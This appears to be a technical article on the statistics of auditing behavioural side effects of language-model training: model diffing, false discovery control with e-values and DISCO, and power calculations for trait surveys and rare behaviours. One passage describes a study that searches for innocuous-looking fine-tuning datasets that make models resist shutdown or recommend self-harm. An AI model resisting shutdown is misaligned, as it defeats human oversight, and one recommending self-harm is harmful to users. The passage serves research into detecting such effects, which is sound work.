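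The share ranged from 88% for the wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to express that view. But prompts on LGBTQ rights revealed 87% of the other personas, which put them among the best prompts for that purpose. A developer therefore can't judge how useful a set of prompts will be by whether the model readily shows the trait they are about.

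These personas are also easy to detect, because an explicit instruction to speak as a Buddhist changes responses far more than most side effects of training do. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how often the method finds small shifts.

### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then compared three pairs of existing models:

- **Reasoning distillation:** Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on reasoning written by the DeepSeek-R1 model.
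- **Knowledge editing:** Llama 3 8B before and after the researchers changed its weights to alter ten facts.
- **Unlearning:** Llama 2 7B and a version trained to forget Harry Potter.

The table gives averages over three runs of the analysis. (The paper's text swaps the counts for BOLD and TruthfulQA, so these numbers follow its table.)

| Intervention | Prompts | Hypotheses | Validated | Mean AUC of validated hypotheses | Same, in other contexts |
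|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

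Some of the side effects of knowledge editing would have been hard to list in advance. One of the ten edits changed the city where a man died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated responses, and on BOLD prompts it described entertainers as political figures. On a standard yes-or-no test using the Persona statements, the probability of agreeing changed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points.

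The 108 validated hypotheses for distillation represent fewer than 108 separate side effects, because GPT-5 described each context largely on its own and many of the descriptions overlap. The paper's main summary reduces them to three themes. Pope and colleagues don't test these themes statistically, but they suggest doing so in future.

As in a trait survey, the many successes made it easier for weak hypotheses to pass. If only one of the 135 distillation hypotheses had been real, it would have needed an AUC of about 0.68 to pass. With 108 discoveries, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold rose to a p-value of 0.04, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.59. The weakest validated hypotheses had an AUC of 0.593.

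The researchers validated no unlearning hypotheses on Persona prompts, which is good evidence against large changes in expressed values and personality. They scored 400 responses per hypothesis on these prompts, enough for an 80% chance of validating a lone hypothesis with an AUC of 0.62, but they would usually have missed one with an AUC of 0.57. On BOLD prompts, the model that had unlearned Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong, but the effect was weak. The two other discriminators validated only one and two unlearning hypotheses across all three sets of prompts, while the original validated ten.

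The TruthfulQA results are less certain than they would be if every scored response were to a different question. Each context has only about 54 questions, so 120 or more scored responses must include several to the same question.

### What a validated hypothesis means

A hypothesis passes if it helps a discriminator identify which model wrote a response to the kind of prompt the researchers tested. Passing is good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence that the hypothesis describes the difference correctly.

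In one distillation hypothesis, the old model adds narrative asides, makes sweeping or contradictory claims and sometimes endorses problematic statements, while the new one reasons step by step and explains its ethical limits. The discriminator could tell the two models apart by looking only for step-by-step reasoning. A developer who wants to claim that distillation made the model endorse problematic statements less often therefore has to score that behaviour separately.

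The persona experiment directly measured this weakness. Hypotheses that did not describe the injected persona usually described something related but less specific, and their mean AUC was still 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did describe it. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis describes the underlying change.

A hypothesis from prompts about a trait can be validated even when the trait itself has barely shifted. On the Persona statements about narcissism, distillation changed the probability of agreement by less than 4 percentage points, yet a hypothesis from the same category had an AUC of 0.90. The new model had started to analyse the statements instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

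### Measuring accuracy and frequency separately

An AUC combines how often a difference appears with how clearly it shows when it does. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, report these separately. They collect hypotheses from responses to 1,000 real user prompts and test them on 500 others. For each new prompt, a judge compares the two models' responses and decides whether the behaviour is stronger in one of them, and in which. Two measures follow:

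frequency = prompts where the behaviour distinguishes the responses / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it points to the right model / prompts where it distinguishes the responses.

One experiment compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), but it was correct on all 17 (an accuracy of 100%). If the behaviour were equally common in both models, 17 correct out of 17 would occur by chance about once in 131,000 attempts. The 95% Wilson interval for the accuracy is 82% to 100%.

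A combined measure can hide this. The harmful-advice hypothesis produces a difference of 3.4 percentage points between the two models. A hypothesis that applies to every prompt and identifies the right model 51.7% of the time produces the same difference, but 500 prompts are too few to distinguish its accuracy from chance.

Kempf and colleagues also report an acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the same prompts that produced them. They rightly treat this as a check for consistency, not as evidence that a difference will recur.

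Some proposed differences can be counted directly, so measuring them doesn't depend on a judge recognising the behaviour. The fine-tuned Qwen model's responses averaged 68 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 496 for the original. A text search found tables in 0.7% of responses from one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 13.9% of responses from another.

Testing on new prompts does not reveal differences that the search missed. Kempf and colleagues also studied a Gemma model that its developers had trained to assume that its user is female. Neither of the two search methods they tried found this assumption, although both detected shorter and poorer responses, which were real side effects. A later check showed that the model had never stated the assumption in its responses to the search prompts, so no method that used only those responses could have found it.

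### Combining evidence from one batch of queries to the next

Pope and colleagues propose a hypothesis, test it once and stop. An automated agent can instead send the model a few queries, look at the results and decide whether to continue with the same idea or try another. Checking ordinary p-values repeatedly during such a search makes false discoveries more likely. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 14% chance of a false discovery.

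Madras and colleagues therefore use *e-values*. An e-value is a number, zero or greater, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the number of dollars a researcher has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

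One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

e = κ × p^(κ−1),

where the researcher chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

The researcher can multiply e-values from successive batches of new responses, and the product is also an e-value. If two batches each have a p-value of 0.01, each has an e-value of 5, and the product is 25. If a third batch has a p-value of 0.64, its e-value is 0.625 and the product falls to 15.6. The researcher may decide after each batch whether to collect another, because no stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable on average.

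### Choosing discoveries with e-BH

The e-BH method is the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate α, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k at which

e-value at rank k ≥ K / (k × α).

The method reports the hypotheses at ranks 1 to k. The table shows an example with ten hypotheses, α = 10% and κ = 0.5. It omits three of the hypotheses, which have p-values of 0.3 or more.

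| Rank | p-value | e-value | e-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 158 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 71 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 29 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.00035 | 27 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 6.0 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 17 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 14 |

The largest rank that meets its threshold is 4, so e-BH reports four hypotheses, including the third.

If the method reports R hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least K/(Rα). Each true null hypothesis on the list adds 1/R to the false share, and 1/R is at most α/K times that hypothesis's e-value. The expected e-value of a true null hypothesis is at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most α. This proof only adds up averages, so it holds however the hypotheses are correlated.

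This protection reduces power. Benjamini–Hochberg would report seven hypotheses in the example, and even Benjamini–Yekutieli, which also allows any correlation, would report six. Converting p-values to e-values is therefore a poor choice for a survey that tests each trait once, but it becomes worthwhile when an agent decides during the search how much data to collect on each hypothesis.

Madras and colleagues applied the e-BH correction to their agents' unreliable lists. They used half of the queries for the search and the other half to test whatever the agents proposed.

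The average false discovery rates fell to 2% or less on text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on image tasks. The target was 10%, and Madras and colleagues suspect that the rates above it come from hypotheses too vague to test properly. True discoveries dropped by 36%, probably in part because the search had only half as many queries. On the text tasks, the loss ranged from 17% for one agent to 75% for another.

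### How DISCO adapts to the number of hypotheses

With e-BH, the researcher has to fix K before the search. If the budget allows up to 30 hypotheses, K is 30, and a single discovery at a target of 10% needs an e-value of 300. If the agent spends several batches on each idea and tests only 12, the threshold is still 300, although it would have been 120 with K set to 12.

The researcher can't set K to 12 afterwards, because an agent might stop proposing new ideas whenever its current one looks very strong. K would then be small when a true null hypothesis had produced a strong result by chance, so the threshold would be lowest when a false discovery was most likely to pass it.

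DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, prevents this by limiting the information the agent has when it chooses the next hypothesis. The agent receives the wording of earlier hypotheses, the number of batches spent on each, and a rough band for each running e-value (such as below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or above 50), but not the responses or the exact e-values. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling or it has used a fixed number of batches. Within a band, the exact e-value of a null hypothesis cannot influence how many others the agent tests, so e-BH can use the number of hypotheses actually tested.

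The false discovery rate is then at most

α × A + K_max × H.

A is the largest average e-value of a null hypothesis that has stayed below the ceiling, H is the probability that a null hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. With κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200, three batches and K_max = 30, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so a target of 5% guarantees a rate of at most 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, the guaranteed maximum rises to 12%.

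The proof also assumes that p-values follow a known distribution when the null hypothesis is true, which researchers can arrange through their choice of test, and that each response depends only on its own prompt. The second assumption holds for a fixed model without memory, but might not if the provider updated the model during the audit.

The table compares the methods' average results over the text and image tasks. Every method except the first has a target rate of 10%. A discovery counts as true if it passes a retest with 100 new queries.

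| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated false discovery rate, text / images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a research log, own judgement | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27% / 53% |
| Same agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% / 10% |
| Batch-by-batch search, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% / 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% / 1% |
| Batch-by-batch search, reporting any e-value above 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% / 1% |

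DISCO generally found more patterns than either the version with a fixed K or the unfiltered agent, but on a task about symmetrical images it found about one, no more than the fixed version. In these experiments, Madras and colleagues used a form of the guarantee that applies only if no null hypothesis reaches the ceiling, a condition they expect to hold in about 97% of runs.

The last row shows that correcting for the number of hypotheses made little difference on these tasks. Reporting every e-value above 10, with no correction, produced few false discoveries, probably because the agents had proposed mostly real patterns. In simulations where real patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded its target rate of false discoveries. Real patterns are probably also rare when a developer looks for side effects after mild fine-tuning.

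Nobody has a complete list of a model's real patterns, so the retest has to serve as the check on which proposed patterns are real. A null pattern has up to a 5% chance of passing, and a weak real pattern will often fail. If the null rate is 50% and a model shows the behaviour in 55% of responses, a retest with 100 queries will confirm the pattern only about a quarter of the time. Madras and colleagues also note that a pattern may not extend beyond one way of generating prompts. A retest can't reveal this if its queries are generated in the same way as those in the search.

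### What "held out" leaves unchanged

Researchers use "held out" for checks that renew quite different parts of a survey, and each exposes different errors.

| New in the check | Can expose | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One judge's peculiarities | Chance in the responses, prompts and training run |
| Responses to the same prompts | Chance in the responses | Unusual prompts, judge bias, chance in the training run |
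| Prompts and responses | Chance in the responses and the choice of prompts | Bias of the judge or prompt writer, chance in the training run |
| Training run, with new prompts | Accidents of one training run | Bias of the judge or prompt writer |

Pope et al., Kempf et al. and Madras et al. all collect responses to new prompts for their tests. Pope et al. call their method highly reproducible because the mean AUC hardly changed across three runs. But those runs repeated the analysis on the same models, so they don't show whether a second distillation would have had the same side effects.

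A much larger project changed only the judge for its main check. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but give a fine-tuned model an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Each dataset has about 150 prompts with responses. The search fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each candidate and used Gemma 4 to judge how often the behaviour appeared. The resulting collection has 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours.

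A search like this favours candidates that happened to score well because of the judge's weaknesses. Ye and colleagues therefore had a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore the stored responses. They kept a dataset if its new score was above the upper end of the 95% interval for the original model and at least three responses showed the behaviour. This removes datasets that scored high only with Gemma 4 as the judge. It doesn't correct for a fine-tuned model happening to give a few unusual responses, because both judges scored the same responses.

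The comparison with the interval is also more lenient than it sounds, because it ignores the noise in the fine-tuned model's score. If both models gave the same number of responses, a dataset with no effect would pass this part of the rule about 8% of the time. If the original model's rate were known almost exactly, the upper end of its interval would lie close to the true rate, and nearly half of datasets with no effect would pass.

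The requirement of three responses helps most with rare behaviours. Suppose each fine-tuned model gives 100 responses. If the original model shows the behaviour once in a thousand responses, a dataset with no effect has about one chance in 6,500 of producing at least three. If the original shows it in 5% of responses, the chance is 88%, and the requirement gives almost no protection against false positives.

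Selecting for surprise makes any remaining false discoveries more likely to be kept. Ye and colleagues measure surprise by how often language models fail to predict the side effect from the data. A fluke can't be predicted this way, so it will tend to look very surprising. Anyone who uses the collection to study why training generalises in strange ways should retest the most surprising examples first.

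Fine-tuning other models on the same data is a stronger check, because it requires new training runs and new responses. Ye and colleagues report that many of the datasets also affect models of other families and sizes, which is good evidence that those effects are real. They have since released an extended collection with 18 behaviours, a newer judge and a stricter selection rule.

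## How many prompts and training runs a small shift needs

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false discoveries by requiring a larger observed shift before it counts as a discovery, so a developer who applies one needs more data to detect the same real changes. A power calculation before the survey estimates how much data is needed, and can show that the planned survey is too small to be worth running.

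### The minimum detectable shift

In the running example, a trait passes the 0.05 threshold if its observed shift is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, from zero. A true shift of exactly 4.9 points would pass only half the time, because chance pushes the observed shift below the threshold as often as above it. For 80% power, the true shift has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Adding the two parts gives

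minimum detectable shift = (z for the significance level + z for the power) × standard error.

With 100 prompts, the minimum detectable shift is (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.5, or 7.0 points. A Bonferroni correction over 300 traits replaces 1.96 with 3.77, which raises the minimum to 11.5 points.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 language models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, is a real case with almost the same numbers. With 100 paired observations, the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power was 0.28 standard deviations for one comparison, and 0.48 after a correction over all 666 pairs of models. At 25 points per standard deviation, those are 7 and 12 points. Changing the imagined respondent's gender had an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that size would take about 540 observations without a correction and 1,740 with the one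 the study used.

An observed shift can be significant even when it is smaller than the minimum detectable shift, so it is a mistake to use that minimum as a second significance threshold, as people sometimes do. The observed flattery shift of 6 points, for example, is below the minimum of 7.0 but significant at the 0.05 level. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, comes close to this mistake. It concludes that the design can neither show nor rule out an effect as large as the 27.6 points it reports, because the minimum was 34.9. But that minimum implies a standard error of about 12 points, so a true effect of 27.6 would pass an uncorrected test roughly 60% of the time.

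The same study rightly avoids calculating power from the observed effects. Such "post hoc power" adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a post hoc power of about 50% in any study.

### Smaller shifts cost far more than extra traits

Replacing the standard error with s/√n and solving for the number of prompts gives

n = ((z for the significance level + z for the power) × s / shift)².

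For a shift of 2 points, with s = 25, a developer needs about 1,230 prompts per trait without a correction and 3,320 with a Bonferroni correction for 300 traits. Halving the shift quadruples the number of prompts needed, because the formula divides by the square of the shift. A shift of 4 points requires about 310 prompts uncorrected and 830 corrected, while a shift of 1 point requires about 4,900 and 13,300.

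*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift when a different language model reads them, had 172 paired cases. That was enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.033, but the observed difference was 0.009. The paper estimates that detecting a true difference that small would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. That estimate is a poor basis for planning the next study because the observed difference is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. A developer can instead put the smallest shift that matters into the sample-size formula, rather than the shift observed in a pilot.

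Adding traits to a survey has a much weaker effect on the data needed for each one:

| Traits in the Bonferroni correction | z for the significance level | Minimum detectable shift with 100 prompts | Prompts per trait for a 2-point shift | Compared with one trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 7.0 | 1,230 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 9.1 | 2,080 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 3.48 | 10.8 | 2,920 | 2.4 times |
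| 300 | 3.77 | 11.5 | 3,320 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 12.2 | 3,750 | 3.1 times |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 13.5 | 4,570 | 3.7 times |

Large errors are very rare under a normal distribution, so raising z slightly makes a threshold ten times stricter. Going from 300 traits to 1,000 therefore adds only 13% to the prompts per trait. The total still grows with the number of traits, since each trait has its own prompts. To detect 2-point shifts on all 300 traits after a Bonferroni correction, the developer would need nearly a million responses from each model.

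The number of prompts needed is also proportional to the square of s. A trait whose paired differences have a standard deviation of 50 points needs four times as many prompts as flattery, and one with a standard deviation of 12.5 needs a quarter as many. Developers usually estimate s from a pilot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) repeats a recommendation from reinforcement-learning research to use at least 20 pilot runs, and warns that 20 is a minimum. A pilot of that size gives only a rough estimate of s. If 20 pilot prompts give a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 19 to 37 points, and the number of prompts needed for a 2-point shift could be anywhere from 700 to 2,600.

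### What counts towards the number of prompts

Miller gives versions of both formulas that include repeated responses. In his example, two models answer 198 right-or-wrong questions. Increasing the responses per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Collecting the same total number of responses from 1,980 different questions, with one response each, would lower it to 4.2 points. All three figures use variances that Miller assumed rather than measured.

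Miller also calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions when there is no response noise, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. His assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 rather than the 1/9 he uses, which would reduce the 969 to 727. His advice is still reasonable, since most evaluations have some response noise.

In the running example, unlimited responses to 100 prompts would lower the smallest detectable shift only from 7.0 to 4.2 points. Detecting a 2-point shift takes at least 440 prompts, or about 1,200 after the Bonferroni correction, however many times the models answer each one.

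Variants of one scenario also provide less information than independent prompts. The developer has to multiply the required number of prompts by the design effect, so a survey with a design effect of 2.8 needs about 3,430 prompts to detect a 2-point shift without a correction for multiple comparisons. The coding-tool study repeated each of its 36 tasks 13 times, and its design effects for paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 468 pairs provided about as much information as 38 independent pairs, so repeating the tasks added almost none.

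Yes-or-no scores need more data than graded ones. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a calculation, made before the study began, that distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 57% with 80% power required 796 observations in each condition. In the running example, 100 prompts are enough to detect a shift of 7 points on the judge's scale. The sycophancy study needed about eight times as many because its calculation is based on independent groups of yes-or-no answers. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of about 71 points, compared with 25 in the running example, and the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation.

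### Benjamini–Hochberg lies between the extremes

With Bonferroni, a developer knows the threshold before the survey starts. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on how many traits pass, so the procedure's power depends on how many traits have really shifted and by how much.

Li, Su and Shyr (2013), in *Sample size calculation based on exact test for assessing differential expression analysis*, use a method that Jung proposed in 2005 for planning gene studies. The researcher decides how many true discoveries, r₁, the study should make on average. If m₀ tests are null and the false discovery rate is f, the p-value cut-off for each test is

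cut-off = r₁ × f / (m₀ × (1 − f)).

Suppose the developer wants to find 24 of the 30 shifted traits. Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level holds the false discovery rate at 4.5% in this survey, so the cut-off is 24 × 0.045 / (270 × 0.955), or 0.0042. With the corresponding z of 2.86, the earlier formula gives 2,150 prompts per trait for a 2-point shift.

The next table repeats the calculation for surveys with fewer or more shifted traits. It assumes that all the shifted traits have shifted by the same amount and that the developer wants to find 80% of them.

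| Method | Shifted traits out of 300 | Cut-off for the p-value | Minimum detectable shift with 100 prompts | Prompts per trait for a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | any number | 0.05 | 7.0 | 1,230 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 150 | 0.021 | 7.9 | 1,560 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 30 | 0.0042 | 9.3 | 2,150 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3 | 0.0004 | 10.9 | 2,980 |
| Bonferroni | any number | 0.00017 | 11.5 | 3,320 |

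With a fixed amount of data, Benjamini–Hochberg also finds a larger share of the shifted traits when more traits have shifted. With 100 prompts and true shifts of 7 points, it finds about 66% of them if there are 150, 39% if there are 30, and 19% if there are 3. In the last case, Bonferroni finds almost as many, at 17%.

The developer doesn't know in advance how many traits shifted, so a cautious plan assumes that few did. Gene researchers face the same uncertainty, and Li and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest effect and the largest variability that seem plausible. They tested their method in simulations of 10,000 genes, 100 of which really differed, and aimed for 80 true discoveries. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the simulated studies averaged between 81 and 92 true discoveries, so the planned sample sizes were adequate and sometimes larger than necessary. The simulated genes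 were independent of each other, but behavioural traits usually aren't.

### Finding most of the shifted traits or all of them

The 80% in these calculations is an average over traits. *Average Power and λ-power in Multiple Testing Scenarios* (2018) defines average power as the expected share of real effects that the Benjamini–Hochberg method declares significant. If the test for each of 30 shifted traits has 80% power, the survey finds 24 of them on average. If the tests are also independent, it usually finds between 20 and 28, and the chance of finding all 30 is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%.

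A developer who wants an 80% chance of finding all 30 shifted traits needs 99.3% power for each. With the Bonferroni correction, this raises the number of prompts needed to detect a 2-point shift from 3,320 to about 6,000 per trait. Thornton's *familywise power* describes a milder case, equivalent to ten real effects, in which each test needs 97.8% power at a threshold of 0.005. Itaddsthat dependence between tests would probably make the problem less severe. In the running example, if every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of finding all 30 traits at 80% power each would rise from 0.1% to about 22%.

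Finding at least one shifted trait is much easier. With 100 prompts and shifts of 7 points, a Bonferroni-corrected test detects each shift only 17% of the time, but the chance of detecting at least one across 30 independent traits is 99.6%. A small survey can therefore establish that training had some side effect, even though its list of side effects will be very incomplete. *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* makes a similar point about social programmes. Correcting for multiple tests reduces the power to detect each effect, but another definition of power may suit a study's goal better.

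### Three training runs are too few for hundreds of tests

To make a claim about the training procedure, the developer has to count each training run as one observation, and most studies have only a few runs.

Suppose a developer trains three models with different seeds and compares each with the same original. This gives three shifts for every trait, and the developer divides their mean by its standard error, which is estimated from their spread. But a spread estimated from three values is very unreliable. When the three happen to lie close together, the standard error is much too small and the ratio much too large. The t distribution accounts for this with higher thresholds. For three runs, the threshold at the 0.05 level is 4.3 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. After a Bonferroni correction over 300 traits, it is about 77.

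If τ is 3 points and each run uses 100 prompts, the measured shift has a standard deviation across runs of √(9 + 4), or 3.6 points. The last two columns show how large the mean shift typically has to be to pass.

| Runs | t threshold, one trait | t threshold, Bonferroni over 300 | Shift needed, one trait | Shift needed, Bonferroni over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 77 | 9.0 points | 161 points |
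| 5 | 2.8 | 13.7 | 4.5 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 2.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 20 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |

With three runs, the shift required after correction is larger than the whole 100-point scale. A trait could still pass if its three shifts happened to be almost identical, but if training really raises flattery by 7 points on these prompts, flattery would pass in only about 0.2% of surveys. Three runs are therefore far too few to test 300 traits separately. Even a test of a single trait chosen in advance would have only about 45% power.

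Tests based on ranks do no better. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods with three runs each, and one method beat the other in every run on every metric. The exact Mann–Whitney test still gave a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per method. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for 300 traits, this test needs at least eight runs per method, even if the two groups' scores don't overlap.

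Movement in the same direction in all three runs is not strong evidence that a trait really shifted. A trait with no real shift does this 25% of the time, so about 67 of the 270 null traits would appear consistent.

Even with unlimited prompts and a τ of 3 points, detecting an average shift of 2 points takes about 20 runs for one trait and 55 after the correction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated 11 and 40 runs per procedure for single comparisons. A Bonferroni correction over 300 traits would multiply those numbers by about 2.4.

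Researchers with few runs can make a broader claim instead. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studied whether a student model picks up traits from training data that a teacher model generated. It used five training seeds per condition and did not correct for the many entities it tested. The paper justifies this by treating each entity as a replication of one general claim, that traits pass from teacher to student, and warns against reading each entity's interval as a separate test. This is sound as long as nobody picks out the most striking entities afterwards. However, all five seeds shared one generated dataset, so the intervals leave out variation between datasets.

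The t threshold is high whenever there are few independent units, whether those are training runs or tasks. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 after a single run. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent observations, so she averaged them and compared the five task scores. The difference was 2.41 standard errors from zero, below the threshold of 2.78 for five observations. A developer using the normal distribution's threshold of 1.96 would have called it significant.

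### Repeating one prompt five times

Some audits ask a model the same question several times under two conditions and compare the responses. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) estimated the power of such comparisons for audits of the brands that chatbots recommend. The simulations covered one model, one prompt and two conditions, with 20,000 repetitions of each design. With five responses per condition, the number several published audits had used, the power to detect a large effect was only 15% to 19%.

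"Large" here means a Cliff's delta of 0.474. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random response from one condition scores higher than one from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. A delta of 0.474 corresponds to an AUC of 0.74, or a Cohen's d of about 0.9. For flattery, that would be a difference of 22 points.

| Effect (Cliff's delta) | Power with 5 responses per condition | Power with 10 | Responses per condition for 80% power |
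|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 1–5% | 7–8% | more than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 5–10% | 22–32% | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 15–19% | 43–63% | 15–25 |
| Very large (0.60) | 28–32% | 66–86% | 10–15 |

The power figures are for the Mann–Whitney test, and the last column also includes a t-test that did slightly better with five responses. With three responses per condition, the Mann–Whitney test cannot give a p-value below 0.05.

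The figures come from simulated counts, and they replace power values in an earlier version that no code in the project could reproduce. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. These are reasons to be careful with this source, but the main result is easy to check. For two independent groups, the usual formula gives 2 × (2.80 / 0.9)², or about 19 responses per condition, which is within his range of 15 to 25.

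His results also apply only to audits of a single prompt. When he pooled 8 prompts and 3 models in one test, three to five responses per prompt were enough to detect medium and large effects. A trait survey with 100 prompts has far more power than a five-response audit, and it measures the trait across situations instead of the response to one question.

### Behaviours that almost never occur

The formulas so far fail for rare behaviours. If neither model encourages self-harm in a pilot with 100 prompts, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so they give a required sample of zero prompts.

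A simple rule is more useful here. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of responses, the chance of seeing none in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of approximately

3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. After 100 responses without a single case, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. (The 3.7% upper end of the Wilson interval is a little higher mainly because that interval is two-sided.) Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and cautions that seeing no cases doesn't establish that a treatment is harmless.

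The 3 in the 3/n bound applies only to one behaviour at the 95% level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that the exact expression also works at other significance levels, which a large survey needs. If none of 300 behaviours appears in the responses and the developer wants all 300 bounds to hold together, the 5% becomes 0.05/300 and each bound is about 8.7/n. With 100 responses per behaviour, the exact expression rules out only rates above 8.3%. Getting all the bounds below 0.1% takes about 8,700 responses per behaviour.

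A developer can also work backwards from a tolerable rate. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number of consecutive responses without the behaviour as

log(0.05) / log(1 − tolerable rate),

rounded up. For a tolerable rate of 0.5%, it is 598. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.5% would be absent from all of 1,000 responses less than 1% of the time, but absent from all of 100 responses 61% of the time.

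Showing that training has made a rare behaviour more common takes still more data. Suppose the original model never shows the behaviour. If training had no effect on the rate, each case would be equally likely to come from either model. An exact two-sided test therefore needs at least 6 cases, all from the new model, to reach the 0.05 threshold, and at least 14 to pass a Bonferroni correction over 300 behaviours. If the new model's rate is 0.5%, an 80% chance of seeing enough cases takes about 1,580 responses from each model without the correction and 3,400 with it. With only 100 responses from each model, the new rate would have to be about 8% without the correction and 17% with it, too high for the behaviour to count as rare.

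Testing at this scale is feasible for a few dangerous behaviours but not for hundreds, and ordinary sampling is impractical for behaviours rarer than one in 10,000. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that deployed models handle more requests, and more varied ones, than testers can try, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still appear after release. It evaluates methods that search for such behaviour directly, by training a model on responses that show it, writing a system prompt or adding a direction to the model's activations. An example found this way can show what the behaviour looks like, but a developer would still need to estimate separately how often the unmodified model produces it.

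## Exaggerated effects and joint estimation of all traits

When a survey has too little data, the developer misses most small shifts, and the few that reach significance look larger than they are. Suppose training has raised flattery by 2 points. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 2.5 points, an observed shift must exceed 4.9 points to be significant at the 0.05 level, so any significant estimate is at least about 2.5 times the true shift. After a Bonferroni correction over 300 traits, the observed shift must exceed 9.4 points, nearly five times the true shift.

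The observed shift averages 2 points over many surveys, so the measurement itself is unbiased. The exaggeration comes from reporting the shift only when chance has made it look large.

### Errors of magnitude and errors of sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give two measures of this problem. The *exaggeration ratio*, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate, ignoring its sign, divided by the true effect. The *Type S (sign) error rate* is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. For a normally distributed estimate with a positive true shift D and standard error s, it is

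Type S error rate = Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / power.

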